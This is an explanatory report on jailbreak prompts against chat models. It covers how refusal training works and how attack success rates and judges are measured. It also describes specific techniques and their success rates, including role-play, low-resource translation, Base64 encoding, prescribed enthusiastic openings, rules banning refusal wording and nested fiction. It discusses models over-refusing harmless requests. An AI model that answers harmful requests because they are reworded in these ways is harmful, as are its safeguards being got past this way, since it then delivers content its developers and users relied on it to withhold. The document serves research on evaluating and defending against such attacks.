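# Persona, role-play, translation and formal-logic jailbreak prompts: what they exploit and which defences have been tested

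## What a jailbreak prompt is and how models learn to refuse

A jailbreak prompt is a reworded request meant to get a language model to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. The AI developer Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Users began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the prompts took no technical skill. Users asked the chatbot to play a character, or rephrased the question, and got the answer it had just declined to give. It is odd that rewording works, since the user still wants the same thing.

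### From predicting text to declining requests

A chat model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes how the developer takes passages from a huge body of text, cuts each one off at some point, and has the model predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of text, in many languages and notations. But pretraining doesn't reward the model for being helpful or decent, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that models at this stage, called *base models*, reproduce the misinformation and abuse in their training text. A base model is also a poor assistant.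 For example, it may well follow a quiz question with another question instead of an answer.

The next stage teaches it to follow instructions. The developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to imitate the replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For a request *x* and a reply *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

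where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the request and the reply so far. In words: make the good reply more probable after this request. *Large Language Models* (2026) draws a useful contrast with examples that a user pastes into a conversation, which leave the weights as they were. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves.

Good replies are often easier to recognise than to write, so developers add a training stage based on comparisons between replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several replies to one request and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The language model then writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more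 likely. Another language model can replace the human raters, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases. Developers usually repeat the procedure, revising the comparisons and the safety policies behind them.

Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses the same two methods with different data. In fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. In the feedback stage, raters mark down harmful replies. Peláez-González and colleagues describe an early version at Anthropic in which some crowdworkers picked the most helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and identified the worst. In practice, developers often put the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in one dataset, so a single round of training has to satisfy both, rather than safety training being a separate final stage.

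Models need surprisingly little data to learn to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning examples and the model then gave safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 5% figure may also mean that the refusals a model has trained on cover only a small fraction of the inputs it can read.

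The outline still holds for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then training towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

### Refusal as a learned response

A chat model computes how probable each next token is, and safety training has made the opening words of a refusal probable after certain inputs. The model contains no coded rule that checks each request against a list and returns a fixed message.

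Developers' practices show that the habit of refusing is separable from the rest of the model. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of its models that exists during training and has no safeguards. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which parts of a request a model learns to refuse. They took a version of the open model Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then removed the harmful part of each training request and tested the model on what remained, such as "Can you help me" or a plan to make a video. The model had refused fewer than 4% of these harmless remainders before the fine-tuning, and it refused all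 of them afterwards. It still refused 71% when the team gave 80% of the training weight to ordinary requests with ordinary answers.

The team next paraphrased the harmless requests in three steps, each further from the original wording. The refusal rate barely changed at the first step (71%), then fell to 64% at the second and 45% at the third. So the model was responding to patterns in the input that carried over to close paraphrases and faded with distance, rather than matching exact strings as a keyword filter does.

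Another result in the same paper shows how often the pattern can trigger refusals of harmless requests. With about 22,000 generic instructions as the ordinary data, the safety-trained model refused 96% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics exercises. Replacing those instructions with just 248 harmless look-alikes of the harmful requests cut that to 1%, but the share of harmful test requests the model answered rose from at most 1.4% on three test sets to between 2% and 8%. These are small models retrained in a laboratory, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial systems. That caution applies less to the mechanism, for which there is newer evidence.

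In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added a single unrelated but harm-related word to the end of each of 130 requests that eight recent open models had all answered. Refusals rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points, although the requests were no more harmful than before. The way developers write refusals may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits refusals into a refusing sentence and an explanation, and finds that the refusing sentence contributes significantly to false refusals. According to the paper, templated text encourages a model to rely on surface patterns.

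All of this concerns over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A jailbreak prompt exploits the same weakness. If surface cues can make a model refuse a harmless request, changing the cues in a harmful request may keep the model from refusing it.

OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers, and Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training. A guard model, a separate model that screens requests or replies and blocks harmful ones, can stop a prompt that the chat model fails to refuse.

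### A definition and a threat model

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the loose term "jailbreak" a definition that researchers can test. A behaviour is *restricted* if safety training taught the model to avoid it. Given a prompt *P* that asks for restricted behaviour, a jailbreak attack tries to get an on-topic reply to *P* by submitting a modified prompt *P′* instead.

Under this definition, what counts as restricted depends on the model's training, not on anyone's view of what is dangerous, so there is nothing to jailbreak in a helpful-only model. The reply must also address *P*. If *P′* confuses the model and it answers a different question, the attack has failed even though the model didn't refuse. The reply need not be correct, however. Wei and colleagues tested whether the model stopped refusing and did not score the quality or accuracy of its answers, although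 they remark that the answers often looked informative. Accuracy does matter when assessing real harm, which is one reason later researchers disagree over how to calculate an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack works.

Definitions of a jailbreak prompt vary in scope. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad one that covers any prompt that attempts to violate a constraint operating while the model is in use. These constraints include filters, classifiers and the system prompt, which is the set of developer's or operator's instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Under this definition, a prompt that gets past a guard model is a jailbreak even if the chat model behind it never had a tendency to refuse. When comparing results, it is easy to overlook that tests of a bare model and tests of a finished product measure different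 obstacles.

A threat model describes what the attacker can do. Here the attacker is a user with black-box access, who can send messages and read replies but cannot see the model's internals. Wei and colleagues add that the user cannot change the system prompt or earlier messages. The user may read a reply and try a different *P′*, though most of the attacks in their paper worked without this step. Peláez-González and colleagues divide the text that reaches a chat model into the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output, and the user controls only the user's messages. This case is worth studying because anybody with an account is in this position.

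In prompt injection, by contrast, the hostile text arrives in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. Suffix attacks compute mostly meaningless strings using a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would shift the output. Zhou, Sun and Meng note in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that this requires access to the model's weights, which commercial services do not expose.

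### The families, with a museum guide

Suppose a museum has trained a chat model to show visitors around and to decline any question about the answers to tomorrow's quiz. A visitor asks for the answers outright. This is the plain request, the *P* of the definition, and the guide declines. The visitor then has several ways of arriving at a *P′*:

- In the persona and role-play family, the visitor asks the guide to reply as somebody else, perhaps a character in a story who runs the quiz, so the supposed speaker changes while the answers requested stay the same.
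- In the translation family, the visitor puts the question in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training), which changes every word and leaves the meaning alone.
- With formal logic, mathematics and other changes of task, the visitor recasts the question as an exercise in symbols or code, so the job looks different but its solution still contains the quiz answers.
- In attacks on written reasoning, the question itself can stay as it was, and what changes is the material around it, which the visitor aims at the reasoning chain, the text that some models write while working towards an answer.

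However a harmful question is reworded, the jailbreak works only if the model can still recover the original question and the new wording does not trigger a refusal. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why both conditions can hold at once. The first is competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing harmful requests. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can interpret a kind of input that its safety training did not cover.

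### How surveys classify attacks

Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies and built three linked taxonomies, one each for attack techniques, defences, and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. They first divide the techniques by the attacker's access to the model. The five black-box branches are modifying the prompt, searching for a better one by trial and error, having another language model write it, spreading the request over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses such as a tendency to play roles. White-box techniques, which require access to the model's parameters, involve altering the model or optimising prompts with its internal signals.

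The list of weaknesses has nine entries, and the methods this report covers fall under several of them. Role-play has its own entry, next to one for hypothetical scenarios. Translation is listed under format handling, along with code blocks and tables. Interference with a model's reasoning is listed as a subclass of learning from context. Formal logic and mathematics have no entry of their own and fit best under format handling.

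A method receives every label that fits it, and most receive several. Of the 16 black-box attacks that Hong and colleagues later ran, 15 have at least two technique labels. This is partly because some labels describe how a prompt was produced, such as "written by another language model", while others describe what it does, such as "conceals its intent", so one prompt can fit both. It is also because attackers combine methods. For example, a visitor who writes to the museum guide in Welsh and asks for a scene in which the quizmaster reads the answers aloud is using translation, role-play and a fictional cover story in one message.

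Other surveys classify attacks differently. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they act during training or during use, and separately by the attacker's access. Peláez-González and colleagues keep the two explanations from *Jailbroken*, add a third for regions where safety training exists but is too sparse to be robust, and put attacks that combine them in a fourth class called "mixed attacks". Some papers still use only the original two explanations, for instance *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

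Zhou and colleagues classify 43 methods from 36 papers by which of four weaknesses each one exploits: inputs that training covered thinly, human habits that the model absorbed from its training text, attention spread over too much surrounding material, and the dependence of each new word on the words before it. All three authors labelled every method independently and then settled their disagreements, a more careful process than most such schemes use.

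Researchers can classify the same attack differently. DeepInception, a 2024 method that wraps a request in nested fiction, is one example. Hong and colleagues attribute its effect to role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Zhou and colleagues classify it only as diluted attention, on the theory that the surrounding story draws the model's processing away from the harmful part. These competing explanations lead to different remedies: training on more role-play for the first, and splitting up or monitoring long inputs for the second. Hong and colleagues caution that taxonomy labels do not establish causality. Testing the explanations requires changing one element of the prompt at a time, for instance removing the fiction while keeping the length, and checking whether the model refuses again.

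## How the success of a jailbreak prompt is measured

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak prompt by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack works. They use it to compare attacks and to see whether removing one element of a prompt makes the model refuse again. This definition doesn't specify how many attempts the attack gets at each request or who decides whether it worked, and either choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

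### Three rates from one experiment

A paper could calculate the attack success rate in any of three ways. Suppose a tester asks the museum guide ten forbidden questions, five times each, in a role-play wording. The guide answers three of the questions once each and declines every other time. Averaged over all attempts, the success rate is 3 out of 50, or 6%. If a question counts as a success when at least one of its five attempts works, the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The tester then tries Welsh and gets answers to two more questions. If a question counts when any variant of the attack works, the rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

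Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the any-attempt version as

ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[ *J*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢₜ) = 1 for some *t* ≤ *K* ].

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q*ᵢ is one request, *y*ᵢₜ is the model's reply to it on attempt *t*, and *K* is the query budget, the number of attempts allowed per request. *J* is the judge, a person, rule or model that returns 1 if a reply counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The average over attempts uses the mean of *J* over the *K* replies instead of the bold **1** and its bracketed condition. When success of any variant counts, *t* ranges over different attacks as well as repeated tries.

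The term "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates usually count goals reached rather than attacks that worked, so a researcher can raise the figure just by making a goal easier to reach. The any-variant rate, which counts a goal as reached if any version of the prompt reaches it, is the most generous. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried 37 attacks on three models and scored the replies from 0 to 1. No single attack averaged more than 0.74 on any model, but picking the best attack for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99.

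### What repetition does to the figure

Let each attempt at a request succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Repeating a jailbreak prompt raises the chance that it works at least once, even if its chance of working on each attempt stays the same. If that chance is 1% per attempt (*p* = 0.01), the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400.

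In practice, requests differ in difficulty, so the formula cannot be applied to the average *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.02 for half the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts now succeed on only 42% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 chat models when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But success within 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

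Published comparisons have mixed success rates based on different numbers of replies per request. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for the suffix attack GCG on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% figure came from 392 replies per request (eight at each of 49 settings), while the 31% figure came from one.

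They also tested how often repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, where the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so I would not draw any conclusion from the gap between 83% and 88%. An attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat sending the plain request 50 times, but few papers run that baseline.

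### Three kinds of judge

The simplest method searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Xue and colleagues counted refusals this way in the experiments described earlier. The method is easy to run and reproduce, but it also counts nonsensical replies as successes.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The classifier in HarmBench, a widely used set of tests, is a version of Llama 2 13B that takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and outputs yes or no. It may do badly on kinds of reply its training examples didn't cover.

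The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to score how useful the reply would be to the person asking. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, is the best-known example:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The judge model sets *refused* to 1 if the reply declines the request and to 0 otherwise, and a refusal scores zero whatever else the reply contains. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. If the museum guide agrees to reveal the quiz answers and then rambles, it gets the lowest rating on both and scores zero, as if it had refused. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is correct, so a confident false answer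 can score well.

Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human raters on 1,361 replies, using the median of five human ratings for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated replies by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The phrase-matching ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT). One motive for the work was a translation attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4. When the team tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

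A judge's mistakes don't cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first model, and rates of 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The difference comes entirely from the judge's different error rates on the two models.

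False positives accumulate when an attack is attempted repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successful, and its errors are independent, it will count the attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every reply was harmless.

### The same attacks under three judges

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, an older public set of harmful requests. They then applied a judge of each kind: refusal-phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, and the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, with a score above 0.5 counting as success. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models.

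| Attack | Replies to choose from, per request | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the request) | 3 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 5 | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 1 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
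| AutoDAN (prompts bred by a genetic search) | 1 | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 1 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. To find out why, the team read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna apparently treated translation as the task. These replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 replies as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations of the request.

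The judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the usefulness score. On Vicuna, persuasion attacks had a success rate of 100% under the usefulness score and 92% under phrase matching, perhaps because some replies contained a stock refusal phrase but then helped anyway.

Changing the number of attempts each method got also reversed their ranking. Under the original settings on Vicuna, DeepInception got one reply per request and scored 32% for usefulness, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When the team gave DeepInception five replies and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The test can't separate the effect of fewer replies from that of fewer starting points, and rewriting still used extra computation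 to produce its prompts. DeepInception's gain does suggest that some requests were harder than others, because five tries should have given about 85% if every request had had the same 32% chance on each try.

In a separate test, the team sent each plain request to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama. When each request was sent only once, no judge had recorded a success. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by usefulness. One researcher read the replies and, without written criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%. Some of the rise therefore comes from judging errors, since the replies included incoherent text containing words from the request. The rest appears to be real, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that safety training makes harmful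 answers improbable without ruling them out.

The study covers three small models and 50 requests, and the team did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B against human labels in this role. The same model also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so persuasion's first place under the usefulness score is somewhat suspect. The attacks had different budgets, so they can't be ranked from the table. These limits do not make the 96% credible, because 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies the team read did not answer the request at all.

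### How far to trust the judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judges on two sets of English replies that people had labelled. One set has 400 replies, including refusals, and the other has 330 and is harder because it excludes them. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their procedures.

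JADES, which splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives each reply one overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score on the first set. F1 combines the share of real successes a judge finds with the share of its claimed successes that are real. On the harder set, more than a third of the replies this judge counted as successes were failures according to the labels, although its overall accuracy was 85.5%.

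Accuracy overstates how well judges perform on that set because only 73 of the 330 replies are successful jailbreaks. A judge that always answered "failed" would score 78%. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the set, reports that one judge based on a guard model got this same score and identified none of the 73 successes.

Huang and colleagues' own method, JailMeter, removes irrelevant text from a reply before judging it. This matters for role-play and code attacks, where much of the reply is story or program text unrelated to the harmful question. One model call splits the reply into pieces, and another extracts the pieces relevant to the question. Two more rate the extract for relevance and brevity, and the extraction repeats until the combined rating stops improving. A final call then judges the extract. The final judge was 87.9% accurate on its own, 90.9%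 accurate after one round of extraction, and 97.3% accurate with the full loop. Huang and colleagues labelled the data themselves, using their own rule that a success must be a complete answer. In Mu's rerun on the same data, JADES beat JailMeter.

The two papers also report different results for StrongREJECT on the same 330 replies. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge model, Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT detected only 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks, with an F1 of 37.5%. Mu used an uncensored Qwen model, so that the judge would not refuse to read harmful text, and got an F1 of 85.0%. A paper that reports using StrongREJECT without naming the judge model therefore omits a large part of its method.

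*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks, and finds that the judges often do little better than chance. In one comparison, best-of-N, which sends thousands of slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. A panel of judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong.

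I don't think this contradicts Mu's results as much as it seems to. The human labellers saw only replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the set is full of cases that fool automatic judges. The near-chance accuracy applies to those cases and shouldn't be generalised to an ordinary mix of replies. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first flagged reply selects for the same cases. The paper's advice is to collect several flagged replies per request before declaring success.

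### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Even a perfect judge of compliance can't show whether the answer is correct. Checking that directly would require experts in fields such as weapons, and a version of the model without safety training for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both requirements by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models in the system prompt not to answer mathematics or biology questions, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention alarming subjects, which triggered the model's own refusals, and used versions about unicorns and potions as the control. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct.

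They define the jailbreak tax as

(*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀,

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of the original model and *A*ⱼ is the accuracy of the jailbroken one, counting only questions that it answered. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from nearly nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of the problems in the school mathematics set GSM8K. After PAIR got past its refusals, the model lost 91% of that accuracy and solved about one problem in twelve. Simply overriding the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from the attack and not from the refusal training. Success rate did not predict the tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

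Souly and colleagues had found a related pattern when they tested 37 attacks on a model whose safety training had been undone, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, so that refusals would not affect the results. In both tests, the attacks that were best at stopping refusals tended to produce worse answers. Nikolić and colleagues found no such correlation across their eight attacks.

Newer evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers less as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions with Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Haiku's loss was larger partly because 19 of the jailbreaks use ciphers and it often failed to decode the question.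 Attacks without ciphers, such as role-play, reduced the accuracy of the models above Haiku by less than 10%. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall, though the team treats this as suggestive because it used only five question sets.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size, up to Llama 3.1 405B. The choice of attacks may explain some of the difference. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses with methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a fixed recipe to wrap or encode each question and reported the best result from ten ways of asking for the answer. Zhu and colleagues studied only one family of models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. I still find it hard to dispute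 their main recommendation that a developer's safety case shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being poor.

### What to ask of a reported success rate

- What counted as a success? Avoiding a refusal, breaking a company's usage policy and giving a complete answer are different achievements, and jailbreak papers have used all of them.
- How many attempts did each request get, and how did the researchers combine them? A curve of success against the number of attempts is more informative than any single point on it.
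- How did the plain request do with the same number of attempts, on the same model at the same settings?
- Were the test requests harmful? Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under prohibited political activities, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. The attacks' high success rate in that category says little about safety.
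- Who or what was the judge, and has anyone compared it with human labels on this kind of attack and in this language? For a model used as a judge, the paper should name the model as well as the scoring instructions.
- Did the judge also guide the attack? If so, the search may have learned to please the judge.
- How large is the margin of error? Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests pin a score down to within about 5 points either way, with 90% confidence in the worst case. The same calculation for 50 requests gives about 12 points.
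- Did the attack face a bare model or a finished product with a guard model in front of it?

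## Why safety training misses reworded requests

In 2023 Wei and colleagues attributed the success of rewording to two causes. One is competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model can read requests in forms its safety training did not cover. Much of the later work on jailbreak prompts starts from these two ideas, and some of it revises them.

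### Competing objectives

The goals of training don't conflict on most prompts, but a jailbreak prompt can make them conflict by adding an instruction about the form of the reply. In the simplest case Wei and colleagues describe, the user states the harmful request openly and asks the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase.

Suppose a visitor asks the museum guide for tomorrow's quiz answers and also asks it to begin with an enthusiastic promise to help. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, and a cheerful opening is harmless, so the guide is likely to write one. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own, and in its training text, people who have just promised to help rarely refuse in the next sentence. The promise therefore makes a refusal improbable, and the guide gives the answers.

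A related kind of prompt forbids the usual words of refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. A model following this instruction is less likely to produce the tokens that open a typical refusal, so it starts with something else and continues from there. A required answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions that call for a single letter.

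Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which they say GPT-4 builds, it is roughly

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[ log π(*z*) ].

Here *r* is the reward model's score for reply *y* to request *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and *z* is ordinary pretraining text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β and γ are weights. Only the reward score favours refusing. The KL term penalises departures from π₀, and the last term rewards predicting ordinary text. A refusal straight after an enthusiastic promise was improbable under π₀, so the KL term somewhat discourages the model from learning to refuse there.

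### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers a wide range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of requests, most of them in ordinary sentences. A model can therefore learn a skill that no safety example exercises. The main example in Wei and colleagues is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn it from web text well enough to follow instructions written in it. Safety datasets probably contain nothing like it, so the model can read the request without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

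Training does not ensure that a model will refuse a harmful request in every form it can understand. The same paper lists other abilities that safety training may have missed, including simple ciphers, translation, unusual output formats and imitating a particular website.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour, so more safety data might not be enough. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained student models to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in quadcopter navigation and in customer-management work by language-model agents. The students imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but had considerably more difficulty imitating the safe teacher on new tasks. The experiments tested agents carrying out tasks, not responses to reworded requests, so they support the explanation only by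 analogy.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies. The developers had already used examples like these to inform safety training. The researchers tried each request once on each model with each of 30 methods, including the plain request, with sampling randomness turned off. They labelled the replies by hand and counted an attempt as successful if the reply was harmful and on topic.

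The table gives some of the success rates on the 32 requests, in per cent.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 0 |
| Prescribed enthusiastic opening | 22 | 0 |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 6 | 0 |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 request and reply | 34 | 38 |
| Base64 request only | 9 | 0 |
| Base64 reply only | 6 | 3 |
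| Opening, rules and Base64 combined | 56 | 66 |
| Strongest combination | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

Several of these methods are ablations, versions of an attack with one element changed to test whether it matters. The rules against refusal wording clearly mattered. They worked on eight of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and five with Claude, but on none with either model when they were reversed to encourage apologies and disclaimers.

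The evidence on the prescribed opening is weaker. With GPT-4, the enthusiastic phrase worked on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Neither worked on Claude.

The results for Base64, Wei and colleagues' best-known example of mismatched generalisation, are harder to interpret. Encoding both the request and the reply worked on about a third of the requests, but encoding only the request worked on three with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Unfamiliar input therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues suggest that the partly written encoded reply also steers the model away from refusing, much as a cheerful opening does.

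To check that the attacks were not tailored to the original 32 requests, the team used GPT-4 to generate more and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The team did not look at these until data collection was over. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three attacks tried worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The 100% in the table is a more generous figure because the attacker gets 28 different tries at each request.

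Targeted training can stop one type of jailbreak but leave a model vulnerable to others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and a role-play prompt that worked on 86% of the 317 requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude. But attacks in other forms still succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless question about a unicorn when it came inside a role-play prompt, so it had apparently learned to refuse that type of prompt.

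The researchers could not inspect the training data of any of these models, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

### Same meaning, different structure

Adding an instruction about how to reply changes what a prompt asks for, so it is hard to tell whether the unfamiliar form or the added instruction made the jailbreak succeed. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) kept the meaning of prompts fixed and varied their structure. They say safety generalises over a set of equivalent inputs if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to all the others.

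Researchers sent harmful instructions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, either in a single message or spread over several. The average success rate was 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. In a separate test with text rendered as images, dividing the text among several images raised the average success rate from 16.4% to 28.4%.

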